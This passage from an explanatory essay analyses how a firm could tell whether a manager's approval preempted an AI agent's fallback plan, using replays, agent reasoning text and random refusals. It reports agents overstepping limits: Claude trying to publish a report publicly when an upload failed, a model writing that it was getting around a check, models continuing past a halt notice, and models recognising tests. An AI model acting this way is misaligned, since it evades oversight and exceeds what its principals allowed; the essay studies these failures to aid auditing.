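The fourth workflow has the office's equations with K set to 1. Let F = 1 if the rejection branch records "Approved" and E = 1 if that status is recorded at all. Then F = ¬A and E = A ∨ F, so an approval preempts the faulty branch, and the modified definition counts the approval as a cause. In the other three workflows, changing the approval to a rejection affects nothing, so the approval isn't a cause on that comparison. The fourth workflow is therefore a demonstrated case of preemption, but its backup was a bug that no agent had planned.

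To show that an approval preempted an agent's plan, an investigator would need evidence that the agent was ready to go ahead, that the other route would have worked, and that the approval kept the agent from starting. The firm can test an AI agent in a way it can't test a person, by saving the agent's state just before the manager answers, restoring it in a sealed copy of the office, and refusing approval. If the agent uploads the report in 50 replays out of 50, it very probably had a fallback plan that day. If it does so in 20 out of 50, its chance of going ahead was about 40%, and there may be no fact about what it would have done if the manager had refused.

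OpenAI replayed some of its own incidents to test new safeguards, but cautions that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. None of the studies described here used replays to show that an approval had preempted an agent's plan. The paired cases in the simulated shop could have shown this, but no model there went ahead after a rejection.

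Anthropic describes an incident similar to the office example. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt. If the upload had worked, the log would have contained one successful upload and no sign of the alternative. But a technical fault triggered the fallback, so the incident is not evidence that Claude would have done the same after a human said no.

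### When the agent writes down its plan

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the firm can keep this text with the log. If the agent wrote "if she refuses, I'll use the folder" before the manager approved, the firm has evidence of K = 1 on that occasion, which the record of actions can't supply. In one of OpenAI's incidents, for example, the model wrote explicitly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around a check.

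The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. An agent that expects approval has no reason to write about refusal, and it may look for another route only after it is refused. What agents write is also an unreliable guide to what they do. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask permission less often when acting than their stated judgements suggest they should. In Munirathinam's server task, the two OpenAI models carried on even when they mentioned the halt notice, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned it in 19 of 20 runs and stopped in 16. Anthropic's automated check excludes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead it to allow a dangerous action. Including them along with tool output made the check worse at catching actions that users had not authorised.

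Developers have become more cautious about this evidence in 2026. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its findings underlined the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note added on 9 September, that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. One reason is that models sometimes recognise a test. The news site Forkast reported that the safety company Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

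An agent that recognises a test might accept a refusal there but bypass one at work, and it might also leave its plan out of its written reasoning. Random refusals in ordinary use are harder to recognise than a staged evaluation, because the report, the client and the folder are all real. But if the agent bypassed a refusal, the client would get the report, so the firm should randomly refuse only reports that it wouldn't mind the client seeing. The test would then exclude the reports that the firm most wants to be able to stop.
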